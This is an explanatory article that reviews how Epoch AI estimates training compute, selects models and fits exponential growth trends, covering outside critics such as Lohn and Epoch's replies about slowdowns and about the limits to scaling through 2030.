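# Criticisms of Jaime Sevilla's and Epoch AI's compute-trend forecasting, with the replies

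## How Epoch AI derives a growth rate from a list of models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The most widely used public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose executive director is Jaime Sevilla. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, volunteers began collecting data on machine learning models in 2021 and founded the institute after the success of their 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues.

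Other people usually cite this work for its growth factor, the number by which training compute multiplies each year. To get it, Epoch lists models, estimates how much compute each one took, plots the estimates against release dates and fits a line. Extending the line gives a forecast. Critics have objected to every one of these steps, and Epoch's researchers have done the same in their own appendices.

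### Why the rate matters

Forecasters like compute because it is what Sevilla and colleagues called a "quantifiable proxy" for progress in machine learning. In May 2024 Epoch AI recommended using its estimate of 4-5x per year as the baseline for expected future growth, before accounting for any bottlenecks or speed-ups. That August, it asked whether power, chips and other inputs would allow growth of about 4x per year to continue through 2030.

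The growth rate determines how quickly regulators' compute thresholds go out of date. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". At 5x per year, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months, so a fixed threshold that covers a handful of models today will soon cover many more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made projections for a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its central projection, with compute growing at 4.6x per year, was around 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment stalls and few developers stay near the frontier, gave 61 models by 2030, and an aggressive one gave 528. Kumar and Manning, who are outside Epoch, used its dataset for a similar forecast to 2028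 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

### Collecting the models

Epoch's database held over 3,700 models in November 2026, by the count in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, but Epoch never uses most of them to calculate a growth rate. The shortest published version of its method is a chart of compute since 2010 with a few notes underneath. For that chart, Epoch AI began with a database of over 2,700 models and kept the "notable" ones, which meet criteria of citations, cost, use, performance or historical importance. It then dropped every model from before 2010 and every model without a release date or a compute estimate, which left 428.

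For other purposes, Epoch fits a line only to "frontier" models, which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines as those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

Each model contributes one date and one compute figure, which leaves out much of the compute its developer used. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a plain-language summary of the 2022 paper, explains that the figure covers only the final training run because researchers rarely report the compute they used on trial runs and discarded versions.

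### Estimating the compute

If a developer publishes a compute figure, Epoch records it. Usually someone has to estimate it, and *Estimation*, a page in Epoch's database documentation, describes two main methods.

One way is to count the operations. For a dense transformer (the standard language-model design, in a version where every part of the network works on every input) the count comes to roughly:

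**training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For a language model, the training examples are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An epoch here means one full pass through the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP needed per parameter to train on one token. To process the token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. It then runs backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work, or another 4 FLOP. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for any given token, Epoch counts only the active parameters.

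The formula is a shortcut, and when a paper gives enough detail Epoch can add up the operations layer by layer. Epoch's example is the original Transformer of 2017. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token. Multiplying by 3 to include the backward pass, by 25,000 tokens per batch and by 300,000 batches gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly 40% more. Most of the difference comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, because they hold tens of millions of parameters but looking up an entry takes no arithmetic.

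The other way starts from the hardware:

**training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation**

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It is typically 30-50% for large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Epoch illustrates the hardware method with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI reported that one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for a day. It did not report the number format, which matters because chips run faster at lower precision. Epoch assumed the 16-bit format, on the grounds that a major company was training the model in 2020, and the V100's peak speed in that format is 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second. For utilisation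 it assumed 0.3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

2,500 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

If Epoch had assumed a utilisation of 0.5, its estimate would have been 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation and the estimate is proportional to that guess. When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch can estimate the training compute from the model's benchmark scores.

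### Fitting the line

Compute has grown so much since 2010 that on an ordinary chart the latest models would flatten all the others against the bottom axis. Epoch therefore plots the logarithm of compute and fits a straight line to it:

**log₁₀ C = a + bt**

Here C is training compute, t is the release date in years, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope, in orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year. A straight line on this scale means steady exponential growth. The yearly growth factor is g = 10ᵇ, and the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. A slope of 0.7 gives a growth factor of about 5, so compute doubles every 5.2 months. With a growth factor of 4, it doubles every six months.

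The regression chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Because the distances are logarithmic, a model with ten times the compute on the line adds as much to this sum as a model with a tenth of it. The line therefore runs through the middle of whatever set of models Epoch has chosen, with the largest ones well above it. Models released at about the same time can differ greatly in compute. Epoch lists Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and Eagle 2, a vision model that Nvidia and several universities released four weeks earlier, at 4.7 × 10²², over 7,000 times less. In the 428-model fit, release date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute.

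The logarithm also keeps the growth rate from changing when every estimate is off by the same factor. If every estimate in the database were three times too high, the line would move up but its slope would stay the same. An error affects the growth rate only if it changes over time. If the estimates were right in 2010 and gradually drifted until they were three times too low in 2024, the fitted growth factor would be about 8% too small, for example 4.1x instead of 4.4x.

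Epoch uses the bootstrap to test how much the slope depends on which models are in the sample. The analyst randomly draws a new list of the same length from the original, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the line and repeats the process. Sevilla and colleagues did this 1,000 times in 2022, also multiplying each model's compute by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates. For all models from 2010 to 2022, the fitted doubling time was 5.6 months, and 95% of the refits fell between 5.0 and 6.2. That range is narrow for such scattered data, but it covers only sampling variation and random errors in the estimates. It does not account for models missing from the original list, and every refit assumed a straight line.

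Whether the line should be straight is a separate matter, and for that Epoch relies mainly on the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). A more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one that it contains, so goodness of fit alone would favour endless complication. BIC charges for it:

**BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L**

Here k is the number of parameters in the curve, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are if the curve is right. A lower score is better. In May 2024 Epoch compared a straight line through its notable models with alternatives, including a line with a kink, where the growth rate changes on some date. The straight line scored 1,351.9 and the kinked one 1,358.1, so Epoch kept the straight line. The result wasn't decisive, because when Epoch repeated the comparison on bootstrap samples, the kinked line scored lower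 in 42% of them.

### The headline rates

Three results have circulated most widely.

| Published | Models and period | Growth factor | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 paper | Milestone models (the earlier name for notable ones), 2010 to 2022 | about 4x per year | about 6 months |
| May 2024 update | Notable and frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4-5x per year | 5.2 to 6 months |
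| November 2026 dashboard | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5x per year | 5.2 months |

The 2022 result was news because it showed slower growth than an earlier estimate. In their 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, had found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than 11x per year. Sevilla and colleagues followed their estimation methods but used 123 systems instead of about 15.

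The latest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which reports that the compute trend among the five largest language models has risen by a factor of roughly 10,000 since 2020. Epoch AI also gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x for the growth rate of frontier language models. Reading down the table does not show an acceleration, because the rows cover different models over different years. A line through the leading language models can be steeper than a line through all notable models even if growth has not sped up.

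### Extending the line

To forecast, Epoch multiplies compute by the growth factor once for each year ahead, so small differences in the rate fairly quickly become large differences in the forecast. Over five years, compute grows about 1,000-fold at 4x per year and about 3,100-fold at 5x.

Epoch tested the procedure on past models in its May 2024 update. It started from GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in May 2020. Growth of 4x per year from there gives a largest model of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5x gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, the two rates give 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, compared with an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵.

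This looks better than it is, because Epoch had fitted the 4-5x rate to data that included both of the models it was predicting. The update also reports a fairer version that uses only models from before GPT-3, in which Epoch found growth of 3.2x per year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extrapolated from GPT-3, those rates put the largest model of March 2023 between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the top of the range is more than eight times the bottom after less than three years. A forecaster in 2020 would also have had to choose which of the two sets of models to use.

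The procedure can fail at four points. First, training compute may grow at a different rate in the models that Epoch finds and counts as notable than in the ones it misses. Second, errors in the compute estimates will bias the growth rate if they change over the years. Third, a single exponential can fit the past tolerably well and still miss a change in the growth rate that matters for the next five years. Fourth, even with a perfect forecast of compute, predicting what models will be able to do in 2030 requires an account of how abilities grow with compute.

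## Which models are counted and how accurately their compute is known

A fitted growth rate describes only the models on Epoch's list, so it depends on how those models were chosen. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues required a system to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of notability: over 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important state-of-the-art result, or deployment in a notable setting. New papers have had little time to collect citations, so the researchers used what they called "a subjective selection" for models from 2020 onward. Those models are the latest in the data, where each point has the most influence on the slope.

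The selection rules were looser still for Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier dataset of model sizes. Sevilla and two co-authors relied on their own sense of what was notable and conceded a bias towards systems they "personally found interesting or impressive". They offered readers $5 for every mistake or missing system. In the 2022 paper, they also dropped five of their 123 systems for using unusually little compute for their time. They picked these out by eye, then chose a numerical cutoff to match. Many came from relatively new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek, so dropping them probably made the trend line slightly steeper.

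### How a skewed sample changes the slope

A skewed sample, like an error in the estimates, distorts the growth rate only if the skew changes over time. Suppose the listed models at first use as much compute as AI models in general, but ten times as much 14 years later. If the gap grows steadily, it adds 1/14 of an order of magnitude per year to the slope, and true growth of 3.5x per year looks like 4.1x.

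Sevilla and colleagues apply the same reasoning in Appendix H of their paper, where they list how their sample is skewed. It favours academic publications over closed commercial systems, English-language papers over others, and large, recent models. They expect that adding less-cited papers evenly from every period would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But they doubt they could add them evenly, because obscure papers from decades ago are hard to find. Enlarging the sample would therefore add mostly small recent models, which would slightly lengthen the doubling time before 2010.

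For recent years they predicted the opposite, that their list made growth look too slow. The compute used to train the largest models seemed to double about every 10 months, compared with about every 6 months for the rest, so adding more small models would shorten the average doubling time.

The argument depends on compute growing more slowly for the largest models. Epoch's later results do not clearly support that, because the answer changes with which models count as large. In May 2024, with a new definition of the frontier, Epoch AI found that compute had grown 5.3x per year since 2010 for frontier models and 4.1x for notable ones. If that is right, a list with too many large models makes growth look too fast. Under the 2022 definition, the same data gave 3.7x for the large models, so such a list would make growth look too slow.

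Sevilla and colleagues did not expect the preference for English to matter much, since most notable research appears in English. Epoch AI's later work on China gives some reason to doubt this. To compare Chinese models with others, Epoch had to drop the notability requirement, because Chinese models had been less likely to meet it. Using data from January 2025, it found that the compute of leading Chinese language models had grown 2.9x per year since late 2021, compared with 4.8x for leading models from elsewhere. A list with too few Chinese models will therefore probably show faster growth for those years than a more complete one.

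The mix of subjects has changed too. According to *Inclusion*, a page of Epoch AI's database documentation, the full database in June 2026 held 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018, and 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onward. In the 2022 paper, the compute of language models doubled every 4.8 months and that of vision models every 6 months. A trend line fitted to all the models therefore reflects the shift towards language as well as growth within each field. The shift was real, but it can't be repeated once most models are language models.

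Epoch tries to add the most prominent releases to its list within days but may take months to add others, so the latest entries include disproportionately many large models. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data for their forecast because they expected that year's entries to be incomplete.

### Admitting models by cost

Epoch has changed its criteria since 2022. The *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, gives four: an improvement on a recognised benchmark, over 1,000 citations, historical relevance and significant use. By April 2025 Kumar and Manning were listing a fifth, a training cost of over $1 million in 2023 dollars. By June 2026 Epoch had raised the citation threshold to 5,000 and the cost floor to $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Its staff could also admit any other model they judged equally notable.

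Outsiders would have had trouble following these changes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has entries for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, none of which mentions citations or cost. Epoch AI still gives the citation threshold as 1,000 on its public data page.

Selecting models by cost is close to selecting them by compute, the quantity whose growth Epoch wants to measure, because a training run's cost is roughly its compute divided by the amount of compute a dollar buys. Epoch's published critics do not seem to have raised this problem with the cost criterion.

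The cost criterion could make the fitted line steeper, as GPT-3 illustrates. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train, so a million dollars bought about 7 × 10²² FLOP in 2020. Their fitted line for all models had reached only 6 × 10²² FLOP by early 2022, so a 2020 model that qualified on cost alone would have been well above it. Few developers spent a million dollars on a training run in the early 2010s, so the criterion adds high points mostly at the recent end.

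With a fixed floor of $1 million, more and more ordinary models would qualify as chips improved. Setting the floor at 1% of the cost of the most expensive model avoids this, but that floor rises with each new record. The models that qualify will therefore tend to grow at the pace of the largest training runs, whatever the trend among other models.

The effect may be small. Kumar and Manning expect most models near the frontier to meet at least one of the criteria, and many would presumably have qualified without the cost criterion. Epoch also records which criteria each model meets, so anyone can remove the models that qualified on cost alone and refit the line. The objection hardly applies to Epoch's frontier fits, which select models by compute on purpose. The concern with those fits is whether Epoch knows about all the largest models.

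### Three times as many models

Epoch AI's best reply to worries about selection is that the growth rate hardly changed when it added more models. The 2022 analysis used 98 compute estimates for notable models since 2010 and found growth of 4.4x per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.8x to 5.3x. By May 2024 Epoch had 333 estimates and found growth of 4.1x per year, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. This is good evidence that the 2022 result didn't depend on which hundred or so papers the researchers picked.

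The comparison is weaker evidence against a bias that both samples share. The 333 models presumably include most of the original 98, and Epoch found the others through similar searches and judged them by similar criteria. The comparison also provides little evidence about recent growth. Epoch estimated growth of 4.4x per year for models released after February 2022, but the 90% interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x.

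The comparison also cannot show the effect of the cost criterion, because Epoch AI was still using the four older criteria in May 2024. In September 2025, after the change, Epoch estimated growth since 2010 at 4.4x per year. The difference from 4.1x is within the margin of error, and faster growth, better coverage or the new criterion could each explain it.

A longer list also can't include undisclosed models. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the largest models of any period probably become public, while smaller ones may not. It knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. Some notable models also have no compute figure. Epoch had estimates for 44 of the 70 new base models in 2023.

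Epoch argued that these gaps would make little difference to its forecast of the number of models. Extrapolating from all notable base models gave 155 new ones in 2030, and extrapolating from only those with known compute gave 140. This comparison doesn't test whether the gaps affect the estimated growth rate of compute. If the developers who keep their compute secret also use the most, the measured rate will be too low for the years in which secrecy spread.

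Kumar and Manning treated their central forecasts of model counts as lower bounds, especially for models far below the frontier. In their main scenario, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest received about 90% of all training compute. They also ran versions in which smaller models received more, but they had no data on how much more was realistic.

### How wrong the estimates might be

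In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their compute estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about two, based on comparing two estimation methods on a few papers. But two methods can agree and both be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption. Their bootstrap also used independent random errors, which largely cancel out in a line fitted to many points, so it could not show the effect of many estimates being wrong in the same direction.

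Epoch now claims less precision than the factor of two assumed in 2022, even for its most confident estimates. It labels each record "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". Since June 2024, these labels have meant 90% confidence that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a Confident estimate, 10 of a Likely one and about 31 of a Speculative one. Epoch gives MedBERT, a medical language model, as an example of a Likely estimate. Its developers reported training it for a week on one V100 chip but did not report the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

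Epoch's example of a Speculative estimate is GPT-4, one of the most important points on the chart. Epoch estimated its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. The label makes more sense as a warning that the estimate is uncertain than as a measured range. Taken literally, it allows anything from 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice the figure for GPT-3, to 6.5 × 10²⁶, more than Epoch's estimate for Grok 3.

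One indirect check on the GPT-4 figure comes from Inflection, which, as Epoch AI notes in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, reported training Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's compute, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the 1.0 × 10²⁵ that Inflection had reported for its previous, weaker model. Epoch therefore entered 1.0 × 10²⁵ for Inflection-2.5 as well. If that figure is right, GPT-4 used about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only a fifth more than Epoch's estimate. But Inflection may have been relying on the same second-hand reports as Epoch.

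How much an error matters depends on where it falls. Take a growth rate calculated from just two models, GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10²⁵ in December 2023. Compute rose about 167-fold in 43 months, or 4.2x per year. If only the later estimate is wrong, by a factor k, the yearly growth factor is off by:

**k^(1/T)**

Here T is the number of years between the models. A threefold error in the Gemini Ultra figure would put the true rate anywhere from 3.1x to 5.7x, and a tenfold error would put it anywhere from 2.2x to 7.9x.

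An error in one model's compute estimate has little effect on a fit to many models. With 333 models spread evenly over 14 years, a tenfold error in the newest one changes the growth factor by only about 0.3%. An error shared by many recent models matters more, especially in a short fit. If a fit covers six years and every estimate from the last two is a third of the true value, true growth of 6.4x per year would look like 5x. The true rate would then be outside the 4x to 6x interval that Epoch AI gives for frontier language models. In a 14-year fit, the same errors in the last two years would only make growth of 4.3x per year look like 4.1x.

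### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

Shared errors are most likely where developers disclose least. When Epoch knows neither a model's size nor the hardware used, it can estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks.

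Epoch AI tested its method for estimating training compute on models whose compute was known, hiding the known figures and comparing them with the estimates. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the real figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, it overestimated compute by a factor of 4.6. Most of the models with known compute come from developers who publish their methods, so the test results may not carry over to the secretive companies for which Epoch needs the method.

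The method can also produce an error that grows with time. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of newer ones. Epoch tries to limit this by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, or to reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when answering. Partly as a result, eight of the 33 models on its list have no compute figure and can't be included in a fit. Seven others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, have figures estimated from benchmark scores.

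The method may also give estimates that are far too low. For GPT-4.5, it used benchmark scores to estimate training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used satellite imagery and other evidence to estimate that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 5.7 × 10²⁶, or about two to nine times the benchmark figure.

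Developers' remarks have provided only loose checks on compute estimates. The benchmark method gave 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the model cost "a few $10M's to train". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch started from a similar remark by Anthropic and concluded that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This ninefold range is too wide to confirm an estimate, though it can reveal a gross error.

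The effect on growth rates may still be modest. When Epoch AI added 11 benchmark-based estimates to its comparison of China with other countries, the results barely changed. Using such estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute would be a more basic mistake. It would be circular, because Epoch calculated the compute from the scores. Epoch warns users to exclude these estimates from such studies and marks them so that users can filter them out.

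### What goes into the total

Even when a model's training compute is known exactly, it can be unclear which stages of training the figure should include. Since November 2023, Epoch AI has had a separate column for the compute used in fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run. In its early 2024 guide, it defined training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. In its current documentation, it still calls the main figure a total but lists fine-tuning separately, so it is somewhat unclear which figure should include a long later stage of training. This matters more as developers use more compute for such stages.

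The compute estimates don't include experiments. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, counting experiments, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

Critics also object to the unit, the FLOP. The familiar complaint that a chip's peak speed overstates the work it does applies less to Epoch AI's estimates, because Epoch either counts the operations directly or multiplies peak speed by utilisation. A better objection is that some FLOP involve more work than others. Epoch makes no adjustment for precision, so an operation on two 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on two 32-bit numbers. Models from before 2019 typically used 32 bits. Chips can do roughly twice as many operations per second each time the numbers get half as long, so some of the growth in FLOP comes from making each operation smaller.

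If typical training had moved from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers between 2018 and 2025, for instance, growth of 5x per year in FLOP would be only 4.1x in a count that weighted each operation by the length of its numbers. Epoch did not track number formats in early 2024, but it now classifies them using a language model, with an error rate of 4% on a test set of 192 models. Users can therefore make this adjustment themselves. The unadjusted count may be better for predicting what a model can do, because developers adopted shorter numbers after finding that models learn almost as well with them.

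## Whether one exponential describes the data

Sevilla and his co-authors joined an existing argument about whether growth in compute had stopped. OpenAI's 2018 analysis estimated that compute was doubling every 3.4 months. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov replied that growth had stalled soon after OpenAI published that figure. As Sevilla and colleagues recount, Lyzhov found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that was the largest model of 2017. At OpenAI's rate, the compute used by the largest model would have grown roughly 500-fold over that period. Lyzhov was criticising OpenAI's trend, as Epoch's did not exist yet, but anyone who fits a single exponential to those years has to explain the same flat stretch.

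### Two trends or one

Sevilla and colleagues answered that both earlier analyses had mixed two kinds of model. They divided the history of machine learning into three eras. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the two-year doubling of transistor density on chips. From 2010, as deep learning became popular, compute for ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began training a few models that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the rest. Compute for these "large-scale" models doubled only every 9.9 months, or 2.3x growth per year.

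This would explain both results. When the researchers fitted one line to all their models from September 2012 to December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's. The giant models all came near the end of that period and made the line steeper. Without them, the doubling time was 4.5 months. Lyzhov compared only the largest models, starting just after the jump, and so found almost no growth.

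They also considered a simpler explanation, that a single trend slowed a little after 2017. They preferred two trends partly because companies had started to spend much more. They cite an estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million.

The weak point of "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" is how Sevilla and his coauthors decided which models were large-scale. They picked the models by eye and then chose a cutoff to match, as they did for the low-compute outliers they dropped. The cutoff was a Z-value of at least 0.76, meaning that the logarithm of a model's compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time. They disclosed all this, said that other interpretations were possible and allowed that the slower growth among large-scale models might be noise. Their estimate that training compute for these models doubled every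 9.9 months rests on 16 models, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months.

They also tried other thresholds. A threshold of 0.76 gave 20 large-scale models and a doubling time of 10.3 months, while 0.54 gave 32 models and 11.6 months. So the doubling time depends little on the exact threshold. But this test can't show that there are two groups, because any threshold will split a scattered set of points into a top group and the rest.

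The two trends also could not both have lasted. By the paper's fitted lines, the large-scale models used over 1,000 times as much compute as the regular ones in 2016 but about 30 times as much in early 2022. If both trends had continued, the regular models would have caught up with the large ones around 2027, which is impossible for groups defined by size.

### A slowdown at the frontier

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the most direct outside test in *Scaling AI* (2023), using Epoch's data. He kept only the models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, then compared a straight line with one that bends to a slower growth rate. The bent line scored 32 points better on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where he counted a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Lohn thought rising costs and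 diminishing returns probably caused the slowdown. He left open whether growth across all models was smoother, because testing that would require a dataset representative of all models.

In May 2024 Sevilla and Edu Roldán replied for Epoch AI and reproduced the slowdown. They found that the compute of frontier models had grown 5.3x per year overall since 2010, but 4.2x per year after a break in about 2018 (90% interval: 3.6x to 4.9x).

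The 5.3x figure depends on Epoch's new definition of a frontier model, the running top ten. Under the old Z-value rule, it would have been 3.7x. Epoch defended the change by saying the new rule was simpler, less sensitive to outliers and closer to what its researchers intuitively meant by the frontier. It also criticized Lohn's 10% rule as sensitive to outliers, since a single huge model like AlphaGo Zero raises the threshold for every later model.

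Part of the gap between 3.7x and 5.3x probably comes from how the two rules work. A Z-value threshold rises with the average, so the compute of models above it tends to grow at about the same pace as the field's. The top ten stays the same size while the number of models increases, so its members move further above the average. The top ten is the more useful group for forecasting the largest training runs. But Epoch adopted it after seeing the data, and the change moved the frontier's growth rate from below that of notable models to above it. The choice of ten itself makes little difference, since Epoch found that any number from 5 to 20 gives growth of 5.2x to 5.4x.

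Epoch's own comparison of curves supports Lohn's view of the frontier. The table gives the BIC for each curve, and a lower BIC is better. A line with a jump can change in level as well as slope.

| Models | Straight line | Kinked line | Line with a jump | Growth per year after the kink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notable models | 1,351.9 | 1,358.1 | 1,361.3 | 5.6x |
| Frontier models | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 3.3x |
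| Frontier models without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 4.2x |
| Top ten language models since June 2017 | 151.2 | 136.3 | 135.7 | 5.0x |

For frontier models, a line with a kink or a jump scored better than a straight line in every bootstrap sample, while for notable models the straight line scored best. Notable models could still have had a change of slope as large as the one seen at the frontier, since their wider scatter could easily hide it. Their mean squared error around the line is about six times that of the frontier models with the AlphaGo systems excluded.

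The frontier result is also less decisive than it looks from the scores. Epoch tested each curve by repeatedly fitting it to nine-tenths of the models and predicting the rest. Without the AlphaGo systems, adding a kink reduced the mean squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51.

Leaving out those two systems raises the recent growth rate from 3.3x to 4.2x. Epoch excluded them as unusual because they learned by reinforcement learning and used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. The 2022 paper had also excluded them in an appendix on record-setting models. For those models, the paper's table gives a doubling time from 2016 to 2022 of 7.5 months without the two systems and 8.5 months with them, although its text gives the slower figure as a year. The exclusion is reasonable, but Epoch warned that the size and date of the slowdown depended on it.

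Epoch still recommended 4-5x per year as the summary and said the trend "has not slowed down in recent years". This is consistent with a slowdown in 2018 if growth has been steady since then. However, Epoch's procedure would be slow to detect a new slowdown. It ignores any break with fewer than ten models on one side, so it can't detect a change until at least ten frontier models have come out afterward.

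The same problem affects the November 2026 headline of 5x per year, which, unlike the 2022 one, covers only the largest language models and starts in 2020. Epoch found a kink in the language-model trend in mid-2020, when these models caught up with the largest models in other fields, so starting around then sensibly leaves out the catching up. The end date is more of a concern. At 5x per year, the reported 10,000-fold rise since 2020 takes less than six years, so the line seems to stop in 2025. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You notes that Epoch has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. If growth slowed in 2025 or 2026, Epoch may not be able to detect it yet.

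### How much the choice of rate matters

Epoch's researchers have published annual compute growth rates of 2.3x (large-scale models, 2022), 4.2x (frontier models after 2018) and 5.3x (frontier models since 2010) for the largest models. Over five years, these rates would multiply compute by about 64, 1,300 and 4,200, respectively.

Epoch's retrodiction of GPT-4 from GPT-3 does little to show whether one exponential describes the data, because the rates fitted only to models from before GPT-3 were so far apart. The rates in the 2022 paper allow a sharper test, since they were published a year before GPT-4 came out. Starting from GPT-3, the paper's rate for large-scale models, 2.3x per year, gives a largest model of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in March 2023, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Its overall rate of about 4x per year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or half the estimate. The separate, slower trend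 for large-scale models therefore failed its first test, which gives some support to Epoch's decision to drop the old definition.

A forecast depends as much on its starting point as on its growth rate. A forecaster in October 2017 could have started from AlphaGo Zero, at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and assumed growth of 4-5x per year. The forecast for March 2023 would have been between 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 20 to 60 times too high. Epoch can reply that AlphaGo Zero was an outlier, but this was much harder to tell in 2017.

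### Why growth should continue at all

A line fitted to past data shows how fast compute grew but gives no reason for the growth to continue. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), an outside paper that relies on Epoch's trend, accepts that growth has been exponential but warns that it will continue only if revenue rises fast enough to justify the expense.

In episode 37 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) asked Sevilla why the lines were so straight. Sevilla said he had guesses but no authoritative answer. His guess was that companies increase the size of their training runs gradually because a failed giant run is expensive and because waiting gives them better algorithms and chips. The compute that a dollar buys had risen about 35% per year, so better hardware explains only about a fifth of the 4x annual growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Longer training runs and shorter number formats added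 something, but most of the rest came from spending more money.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch study, similarly attributes the growth mainly to larger clusters, which now contain over 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars. If spending drives the trend, its continuation depends on whether developers can keep spending more and whether the money keeps buying more compute.

Epoch's main answer is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Sevilla and others published in August 2024. Instead of extending the line, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four inputs would allow by 2030:

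| Limit | Largest possible training run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Power, spread across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing data through the network ("latency") | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

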